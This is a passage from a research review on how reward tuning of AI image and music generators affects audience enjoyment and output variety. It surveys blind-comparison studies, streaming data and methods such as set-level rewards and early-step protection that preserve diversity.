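where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression peaks at x = 12, which is the inverted U again. But the curve is shallow. The chance goes from about 79% at the second exposure to just under 80% at the twelfth and roughly 75% at the fortieth. For classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, the researchers found only a slow decline.

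The data probably understate boredom, because anyone who gave up on a song after five plays never reached 40 exposures. Most listeners who reached 40 were fans of the artists. Even among fans, the peak came at different points for four songs on the same Adele album, so a single number can't describe how long people keep enjoying music.

Reviews of the research don't settle the matter. Sguerra and colleagues cite one in which 50 of 57 music studies fit the inverted U, but that review also counted results that fit only one side of the curve, so a steady rise or fall would count. They also cite an analysis of 268 exposure curves that found the inverted U overall but the opposite shape for sounds.

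None of these studies used generated works. Repeated exposure can make people like music and pictures less, but it often makes them like them more, and nobody has shown that people tire of optimized work faster than unoptimized work.

### Blind comparisons of AI and human work

People often like AI work at least as much as human work when they don't know who made it. Porter and Machery (2024) tested this with poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They gave 1,634 non-expert readers ten poems each, some by a well-known poet and some by ChatGPT in that poet's style. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, with 696 people, the AI poems got higher ratings for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

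Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. That fits the concern about first impressions, since an immediately clear poem has an advantage on a first reading, but the experiment didn't test whether the advantage fades. ChatGPT is tuned on human preferences, so the result shows that tuned output can beat celebrated human work with lay readers. Nobody rated poems from the base model, however, so we can't tell whether tuning helped.

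Scott Alexander's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* (2024) reports an informal test in which about 11,000 people tried to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The median score was 60%. The two pictures that people most often chose as their favorite were both by AI, and the same two led even among people who said they loathed AI art. Alexander tried to pick good pictures, so the test shows what generators can do when a discerning person chooses among their outputs, not what they typically produce.

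*Echoes of Humanity* (2025), a study of how human AI music sounds, cites a much older comparison of pictures. In 1966, the engineer A. Michael Noll showed 100 people a Mondrian painting made of short black bars and a computer-generated picture in a similar style. Only 28% correctly identified the computer's picture, and 59% preferred it. It was less regular than the Mondrian because Noll's program had placed the bars more randomly, and Noll thought people took the disorder for human creativity.

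*Dream machine* (2026) reports that 97% of listeners couldn't reliably distinguish AI music from human music in a 2025 blind test by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. The figure depends on what counts as success, since someone guessing about three songs has only a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. Listeners who can't tell which songs are AI-generated may also still enjoy one kind more than the other. The earlier piano study came closer to testing enjoyment. Its listeners gave generated performances about as many first-place votes as human ones, although the clips lasted only 15 seconds.

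The results don't all favor AI. Another study cited in *Echoes of Humanity* found that people perceive AI-generated music as less expressive than comparable human-made music. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), one listener wrote that an upbeat AI piece "sounded like it was made for an advertisement". The paper interprets the remark as a comment on both polish and emotional neutrality, which is close to what critics of tuning fear. But some listeners felt indifferent to all the pieces, including the human ones.

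### What the label does

Knowing that AI made a work can change how people judge it. To separate this effect from that of the work itself, researchers have to show the same work under different labels. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some readers that the poems were by humans, told others that they were by AI, and told the rest nothing. Readers who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower, whether a human or AI had written it.

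The two effects can hide each other. Suppose readers rate an AI poem 0.3 points higher than a human poem for its words, but 0.5 points lower for its label. The AI poem would win a blind test by 0.3 points and lose by 0.2 once readers knew the source. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that the poem itself was worse.

*Dream machine* also describes a 2025 report by the consulting firm Bain & Company, which found that, other things being equal, audiences engaged much less with work labeled as AI than with work labeled as human. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners' attitudes toward AI strongly shaped how they evaluated the music. Several said that an artist's personality or the history behind a song influenced their judgment, and that AI music lacked soul. Others welcomed AI as a tool, and one praised the talent it takes to use it well.

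Not all of this is bias, because a listener who values a breakup song partly because the singer went through the breakup has a reason to care where it came from. Blind tests exclude that reason by design. But that reason isn't evidence against tuning, since a song from an untuned generator would carry the same label and have no more lived experience behind it.

Expertise might have more influence on how the work affects people. Porter and Machery tested non-experts, who preferred poems that were easy to understand. People who read poetry often may not share that preference. In Alexander's test, professional artists were somewhat better than others at spotting AI pictures. Neither result shows whether experts would enjoy tuned work less than untuned work.

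### What people favorite, save and play

Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024) is one of the largest studies of pictures outside the laboratory. They analyzed more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing site to see what changed when artists adopted image generators. Output rose by 25%, and the likelihood that a view led to a favorite rose by 50% over time. The pictures became less visually novel, both on average and at their most original. Their subject matter also became less novel on average, although the most original subjects became even more original.

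So viewers rewarded the work more while its visual variety declined. This weighs against the claim that people miss lost variety, at least over the period of the study. But a favorite is a quick response to one picture, so it is closer to a first rating than to a sign of lasting attachment. Peers also tended to respond better to artists who explored more novel ideas with the help of AI. Zhou and Lee compared artists before and after they adopted AI, not tuned generators with untuned ones, so we can't attribute either trend to tuning.

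*Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that AI tracks passed half of all daily uploads to Deezer in July 2026. But they account for only 1 to 3% of listening, according to an article on the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026), and much of that listening may be fake. *Dream machine* reports Deezer's figure that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, for instance because bots played them to collect royalties.

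These numbers are poor evidence that people dislike the music, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer had excluded more than 42 million of them by October 2026. New tracks also compete with decades of famous recordings. A fairer comparison would be with new songs by unknown human artists that Deezer also didn't recommend, and many of those probably get few plays too.

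Playlist data suggest the opposite. In a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*), 74% of music streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own records show that 57% of its users have some. If the two groups are comparable, at least 31% have AI songs in their playlists without realizing it. Saving a song suggests more attachment than rating a ten-second clip highly, though someone can save a song and never play it again. In the same poll, 80% wanted AI music to be labeled, even though many people apparently can't hear the difference.

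None of these figures measures how often people replay, skip or pay for AI songs compared with similar human songs. Streaming services have the records to find out. They could follow listeners who came across both kinds of song in the same way and count how many still played each song after a month. That would test AI music in general, but to test the effect of tuning, a developer would also have to release songs from the base model.

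### Could polished work change taste itself?

People who keep seeing polished work may come to want it, and their ratings would then train the next generators. Guo and colleagues' conference poster describes this as two loops. In the private loop, someone asks an image generator for blur, decay or grief, gets a polished picture instead, and gradually accepts polish as what good output looks like. In the public loop, polished pictures fill people's feeds and start to seem normal. People's choices then enter the data for the next reward model, which rewards polish more strongly.

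The poster argues this without testing it, but other research supports some of the steps. For the public loop to work, seeing some polished pictures must make people like other pictures in the same style. In his reply, Cutting describes a 2000 experiment in which people who had seen certain Chinese characters or polygons also came to like unfamiliar ones of the same kind, though less strongly. Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Taste in Art*, found that people rated certain abstract paintings higher after a lecture with images of stained tissue. A lecture on town history without pictures had no such effect. So exposure can change taste for things people haven't seen, even when the original images weren't art.

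The loop also requires raters to see a lot of generated work, and many already do, including the users who supplied the choices for Pick-a-Pic.

A modest shift in taste could noticeably change a tuned model. Suppose 55% of raters prefer polished pictures, and exposure adds 9 percentage points, as much as Cutting's slides did. On a Bradley-Terry scale, polished pictures' lead would grow from 0.2 to about 0.58 points. If the base model makes both styles equally often, tuning at β = 0.1 would make 99.7% of its output polished after the shift, compared with 88% before. With a very weak KL penalty, the generator would already produce almost only polished pictures, so the loop could hardly narrow its output further. It would mainly reduce the audience's interest in the alternatives.

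Boredom works against the loop. If people respond to polished pictures as the students did to Kinkade's, their ratings should drift away from polish, and retraining the reward model on those ratings would pass the change on to the generator. The experiments don't show which tendency is stronger after years of exposure. Cutting's students saw each painting for at most about eight seconds in total, far less exposure than people get from a daily feed.

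Researchers could test for the loop by asking new raters to judge the image pairs that annotators judged for Pick-a-Pic in 2023. If exposure has shifted taste toward polish, the new raters should choose the more polished image more often than the original annotators did. Such a shift could have other causes, such as changing fashions in pictures, but finding no shift would count against the hypothesis.

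## Can a model be tuned for quality without losing variety?

Several methods keep more of a generator's variety than ordinary tuning does, at about the same predicted quality. Most of them slow the loss of variety rather than prevent it, and nearly all the evidence comes from automatic measures. Only one of the studies below had people judge how varied the outputs were.

### Stopping before the collapse

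The simplest remedy is to stop training before the outputs visibly degrade. In *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) show how much variety is lost by then. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the LAION aesthetic score, using 40 simple prompts about animals. For two established methods, DDPO and DRaFT, they used the last version saved before the pictures collapsed. They measured diversity as the average perceptual distance between pictures, and used ImageReward as a check because the training didn't use it.

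| | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO, stopped early | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| DRaFT, stopped early | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Expectation-maximization | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Search without tuning | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

The two versions whose tuning was stopped early had lost more than a quarter of the base model's diversity. Stopping early avoids the worst damage, but variety starts to fall well before the pictures look broken.

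Lee and colleagues propose a method that alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, a search program tries several candidates at each stage of denoising and favors those likely to end in a high-scoring picture. In the maximization step, training makes the generator more likely to produce the pictures the search found. The next search then starts from the improved generator.

The second step, maximization, measures the mismatch in the opposite direction from the usual KL penalty. In the earlier example, the usual divergence was only ln 2 when the tuned model dropped half of the base model's outputs. The maximization step averages over the pictures that the search found, so the divergence would be infinite if the generator gave any of them zero probability. Training therefore strongly discourages dropping a whole style.

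The search still favors high scores. Ideally, each round multiplies the probability of a picture by exp(r/α), where r is its score and α sets how selective the search is. After k perfect rounds, the result is the base model's probability times exp(kr/α), which is the earlier formula with β equal to α/k. Ten rounds would therefore narrow the output as much as cutting β to a tenth. This calculation ignores search errors and the method's discount on early steps, but it fits the finding that diversity still fell, though more slowly than with the older methods.

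The last row of the table shows an existing method that searches for high-scoring pictures without changing the generator. It matched DRaFT's aesthetic score and kept all of the base model's diversity, but every new picture needs its own search, which takes much more computation than ordinary generation.

### Protecting the early steps

A diffusion model settles most of a picture's composition early and fills in the detail later. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues measured this by generating pictures that shared their first few denoising steps and were then denoised separately. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the variety.

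The usual KL penalty constrains the early steps least. At each step, it divides the squared difference between the tuned and base models' predictions by the variance of the noise, which is largest at the start. If the noise's standard deviation is four times as large early on, the penalty for a change of the same size is only a sixteenth as large. Liu and colleagues therefore removed the division for the first four steps and dropped the penalty for the rest, where the tuned model mostly refines detail.

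Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, go further and let the base model carry out the early steps before the tuned model takes over. Combining two existing models this way requires no further training, but an ordinary tuned model had to handle at least half of the steps to produce attractive pictures. They therefore trained a model specifically for the late steps, adding noise to real photographs and tuning the model to turn the noisy images into higher-scoring pictures. With SDXL, the larger of two generators, the base model could then do 35 of the 40 steps.

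Across two generators and two reward models, pictures made from the same prompt were 21 to 71% more diverse than with ordinary tuning. The score used in tuning fell by 6% in one case and by about 2% or less in the others.

Sorokin and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare rows of pictures, which gives viewers a chance to notice repetition. Here is how often they favored the new method over ordinary tuning:

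| | More diverse | More attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned on HPSv2.1 | 74% | 46% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned on PickScore | 74% | 73% |
| SDXL, tuned on HPSv2.1 | 69% | 72% |
| SDXL, tuned on PickScore | 77% | 69% |

People could see the extra variety, and in three of the four setups they also found the more varied rows more attractive. They may have preferred those rows because they had fewer defects, not because they were more varied. Ordinary tuning produced recurring defects, such as spots of light in the background, and the new method produced fewer of them. In the first setup, people noticed the added variety just as often but didn't find the pictures more attractive.

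This remedy requires storing two models, which can be impractical when they are large. It also preserves variety in pose and composition better than variety in surface detail, because the base model sets the pose and composition but the tuned model still adds the surface detail. Twenty portraits could have different poses but the same glossy skin.

### Rewarding the set instead of the item

Most reward models score each output alone, so nothing in the score reflects how common that kind of output has become. The second part of *DiverseGRPO* corrects for this with a bonus for rarity. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of pictures, and a program sorts them into clusters by visual similarity. The reward for a picture is

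quality score + 0.7 · √(N/n)

where N is the number of pictures in the group and n is the number in that picture's cluster. Suppose a group has six front views of an elephant and two side views. The bonus is 0.81 for each front view and 1.40 for each side view, so a side view can score 0.59 points lower for quality and still earn the same reward. As side views become more common, their bonus shrinks.

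In the earlier example, a style with a 0.2-point lead took over the whole output without a KL penalty. With this bonus, two styles would earn equal rewards at shares of about 60% and 40%, so neither would disappear. The exact split depends on the range of the quality scores.

Liu and colleagues tested the bonus together with the early-step constraint on three combinations of generator and reward model. Diversity was 14 to 19% higher than with ordinary tuning, and quality scores were equal or slightly better, all by automatic measures. Ordinary tuning was easy to beat on diversity because it ran without a KL penalty, which had slowed its improvement too much for a fair comparison. With the bonus and constraint, diversity still fell during training, but more slowly.

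A rarity bonus can also reward mistakes. A picture with a warped limb may end up in a small cluster, and only a low quality score would stop the bonus from encouraging more like it. HPSv2 barely distinguished correct pictures from structurally flawed ones in the earlier test, so it would do little to prevent this.

*DRAGON* describes a more general method, which scores a whole set of outputs at once. One of its rewards is the Fréchet audio distance (FAD) between a batch of generated clips and a reference set of real music. To see why this can favor variety, suppose that tempo is the only feature and that half of the reference clips run at 80 beats per minute and half at 120. The reference then has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. With a single feature, the FAD formula reduces to

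(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose also that a reward model gives every fast clip 7.0 points and every slow clip 6.8. For a set of four clips, the two kinds of score are as follows:

| Generated set | Average of the individual scores | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Four fast | 7.00 | 800 |
| Three fast, one slow | 6.95 | 107 |
| Two fast, two slow | 6.90 | 0 |
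| One fast, three slow | 6.85 | 107 |

The average of individual scores cannot be higher than the best score in the set, so four copies of the best clip always average at least as high as any mixture. The balanced set has the best FAD, although no single clip in it is better than before.

A score for a whole set doesn't measure each clip's contribution, so the researchers use a simple search. The generator makes two clips for each prompt, forming two sets. Starting from the better set, a program goes through the prompts one at a time, swaps the two clips and keeps the swap if the set's score improves. Training then makes the clips in the final set more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In the example, the search would swap a slow clip into a set of four fast ones, but not into a set that already had two slow clips.

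The researchers tuned a generator of 32-second instrumental clips with 20 different rewards. Variety, as measured by the Vendi score, fell by 17.7% on average when they minimized FAD separately for each clip, but by only 3.2% when they minimized it for the whole set. Part of that difference may come from weaker tuning. On the researchers' own predictor of listeners' ratings, clips from set-level tuning scored higher than clips from the base model 54% of the time on average, compared with about 60% for clip-by-clip tuning, where 50% would mean no change.

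The researchers also used the Vendi score, which measures variety, as a reward. This raised the score by 41% but distorted the music. When they instead chose the reward at random between the Vendi score and predicted ratings at each training step, both improved.

Listeners didn't judge any of the set-level versions. In a blind test, 21 people compared 5-second snippets from the base model and two models tuned clip by clip. They chose the model tuned on predicted ratings 60% of the time and the one tuned on per-clip FAD 61% of the time. Based on the predicted ratings, the first model should have won 85% of the time, which is another sign that those ratings were inflated.

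A set-level reward preserves the variety of its reference set, which may not be the variety listeners want. Tuning toward one collection of music often moved the output further from another. If every recording in the reference set were quantized, perfectly quantized output would get the best score for timing.

### Choosing one taste instead of averaging many

Some developers have changed whose taste they train their models to match. In 2025, the image-generation company Krea released FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, which develops the Flux generators. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the model "opinionated" and says it overcomes the oversaturated "AI look".

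Krea's release post, which *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes at length, says that large and varied data help with goals that have a right answer, such as anatomy or legible text. For aesthetics, it says it is "almost adversarial to mix different aesthetic tastes together". In its example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another prefers minimalist drawings, and training on both people's choices gives a model that isn't biased enough toward either style to please anyone. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), which summarizes Krea's findings, lists the typical results as simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and similar color grading. Krea therefore used a smaller, carefully chosen collection with a clear artistic direction, and found that fewer than a million samples were enough.

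The earlier formulas suggest how such a compromise could become bland. Suppose the first user gives fashion photographs 2 extra points and drawings 2 fewer, while the second does the reverse. Both give bright pictures 0.2 extra points. When a reward model averages their scores, the strong preferences cancel, leaving only the weak shared preference for bright pictures. If the base model makes bright and dark pictures equally often, tuning at β = 0.04 makes more than 99% of them bright, even though neither user cares much about brightness.

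That supports Krea's choice, and some evidence suggests the choice worked. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Flux Krea followed requests for deliberately rough pictures better than the other Flux generators did. *The rise of opinionated models* also reports an informal comparison. Its author had a language model describe three photographs, then gave the descriptions to FLUX.1 Krea and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the first comparison, a picture of a cat, the author found OpenAI's version more accurate but preferred Krea's. This is one person's view of a few pictures. A proper test would tune the same generator twice, once on mixed tastes and once on a single taste, and have people with different tastes judge both.

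A model tuned on one art director's choices will still mostly produce the kind of pictures that director likes. Users who share the director's taste get better pictures, but others may be worse off than with a model tuned to a compromise between tastes. Variety could return if many developers tuned their models to different tastes, as *the rise of opinionated models* predicts animation studios and production houses will. The variety would then be across models rather than within each one, so users would have to know which model to use.

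### Letting each user set the taste

A personalized reward model gives the same picture different scores for different people. It can help most where tastes differ most, as they did for the abstract paintings in Leder and colleagues' study. But the study that fitted personal scores for users of an image generator included only the most active users, and a new user provides much less data to learn from.

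Personal rewards can restore variety across the population while reducing the variety each person sees. Suppose someone picks warm pictures over cold ones 55% of the time, depending on mood. As with the bright pictures above, heavy tuning on that person's score would make nearly all the pictures warm. Another user may get nearly all cold ones. The service as a whole would still produce plenty of both, but the first user would almost never see a cold picture, even on days when they would have liked one. Since people often come to like what they see repeatedly, the user's later choices could then confirm the preference for warm pictures.

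A less risky option is to let users set the style themselves. Krea (2026) complains that most image models default to something "polished, safe, and nice", and aims for a wide range of styles in its next model, Krea 2. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes a system in which users supply one or more reference images, set how strongly each should influence the result and mix several styles by weight. Unlike a learned profile, these settings are visible, and users can change them at any time. But the system helps most when people already have an example of what they want, and the report includes no test of whether it leads them to make more varied pictures.

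Krea also publishes Raw, a version of the model that users can train further on their own material (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026, *Krea 2*, model code page). This training gives skilled users more freedom than any setting, though few people will train a model to get the pictures they want.

### Is this an ordinary engineering problem?

An optimist could argue that lost variety is a fixable fault, like the malformed hands that early image generators often drew. Developers measured that fault and worked on it, and it became much less common. On this view, variety fell because developers rewarded the quality of single outputs and forgot to measure anything else, so the problem should fade once they include variety in the objective.

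The results support much of this. Set-level tuning in *DRAGON* reduced variety by only 3%, and rewarding an accompaniment program for resembling real music restored most of the variety it had lost. LOOP scored higher than an older method and produced more diverse pictures. Krea 2 ranks among the top ten models on a public text-to-image leaderboard, so a model can aim for a wide range of styles and still be competitive.

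But tuning for quality can keep pushing a model toward sameness even after developers have corrected for it. Krea 2 includes a prompt expander, a language model that turns a user's short request into a detailed description for the image generator. Its developers tuned it partly on the quality of the resulting pictures and added a reward for visual differences between pictures made from the same request. They tried to phase that reward out, but the outputs quickly became less varied when its weight got too small, so they kept it throughout training. This is one company's experience, reported without figures, but it is what the theory predicts when little in the objective favors variety.

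So the loss of variety looks controllable, as long as developers keep correcting for it. The comparison with fingers is also imperfect, because a hand has a correct number of fingers, but nobody has established how varied a generator's output should be. In these studies, the researchers chose the weight of the diversity reward by looking at automatic scores and sample outputs.

Diversity measures can also miss differences that people care about. The image studies compare embeddings or perceptual distances, which respond to visible differences in subject, pose and color. These measures don't show whether a set of pictures includes anything sad or deliberately ugly, so a generator could meet its diversity target with only cheerful pictures.

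### Remedies for music, and for expression

Most of this work concerns images. Lee and colleagues also tried expectation-maximization on DNA sequences, but not on music. The remedies tested on music are *DRAGON*'s rewards, the realism reward for live accompaniment, and *JAM*'s additional training on real songs. That training reduced the drift away from real music, but *JAM* didn't measure whether the songs became more varied.

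The approach in *ImageReFL* might also work for music. The generator in *DRAGON* is a diffusion model, so a base model could handle its early steps and the tuned model the later ones. This may not protect expressive performance, because if timing and loudness form late, along with the fine detail of the sound, the tuned model would still control them.

These remedies mainly address diversity collapse, and none specifically targets expressive timing or loudness within each clip. FAD and the Vendi score could reflect a loss of expression only if the embedding captured it, and *DRAGON* doesn't test whether its embeddings do.

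A set-level reward could be adapted for this purpose, since *DRAGON*'s method works with any score a program can calculate for a set, even one that gives no gradient. A developer could measure how far the notes in each clip stray from the beat and how the loudness changes over a phrase, then compare the spread of those measurements with that in recordings of the same style. A jazz generator would score badly if all its soloists landed exactly on the downbeat, but a dance music generator would not. The measurements would have to include patterns, such as delayed downbeats with offbeats on time, because random jitter could match the overall amount of deviation. Listeners who know the style would also have to judge whether the result sounds better.
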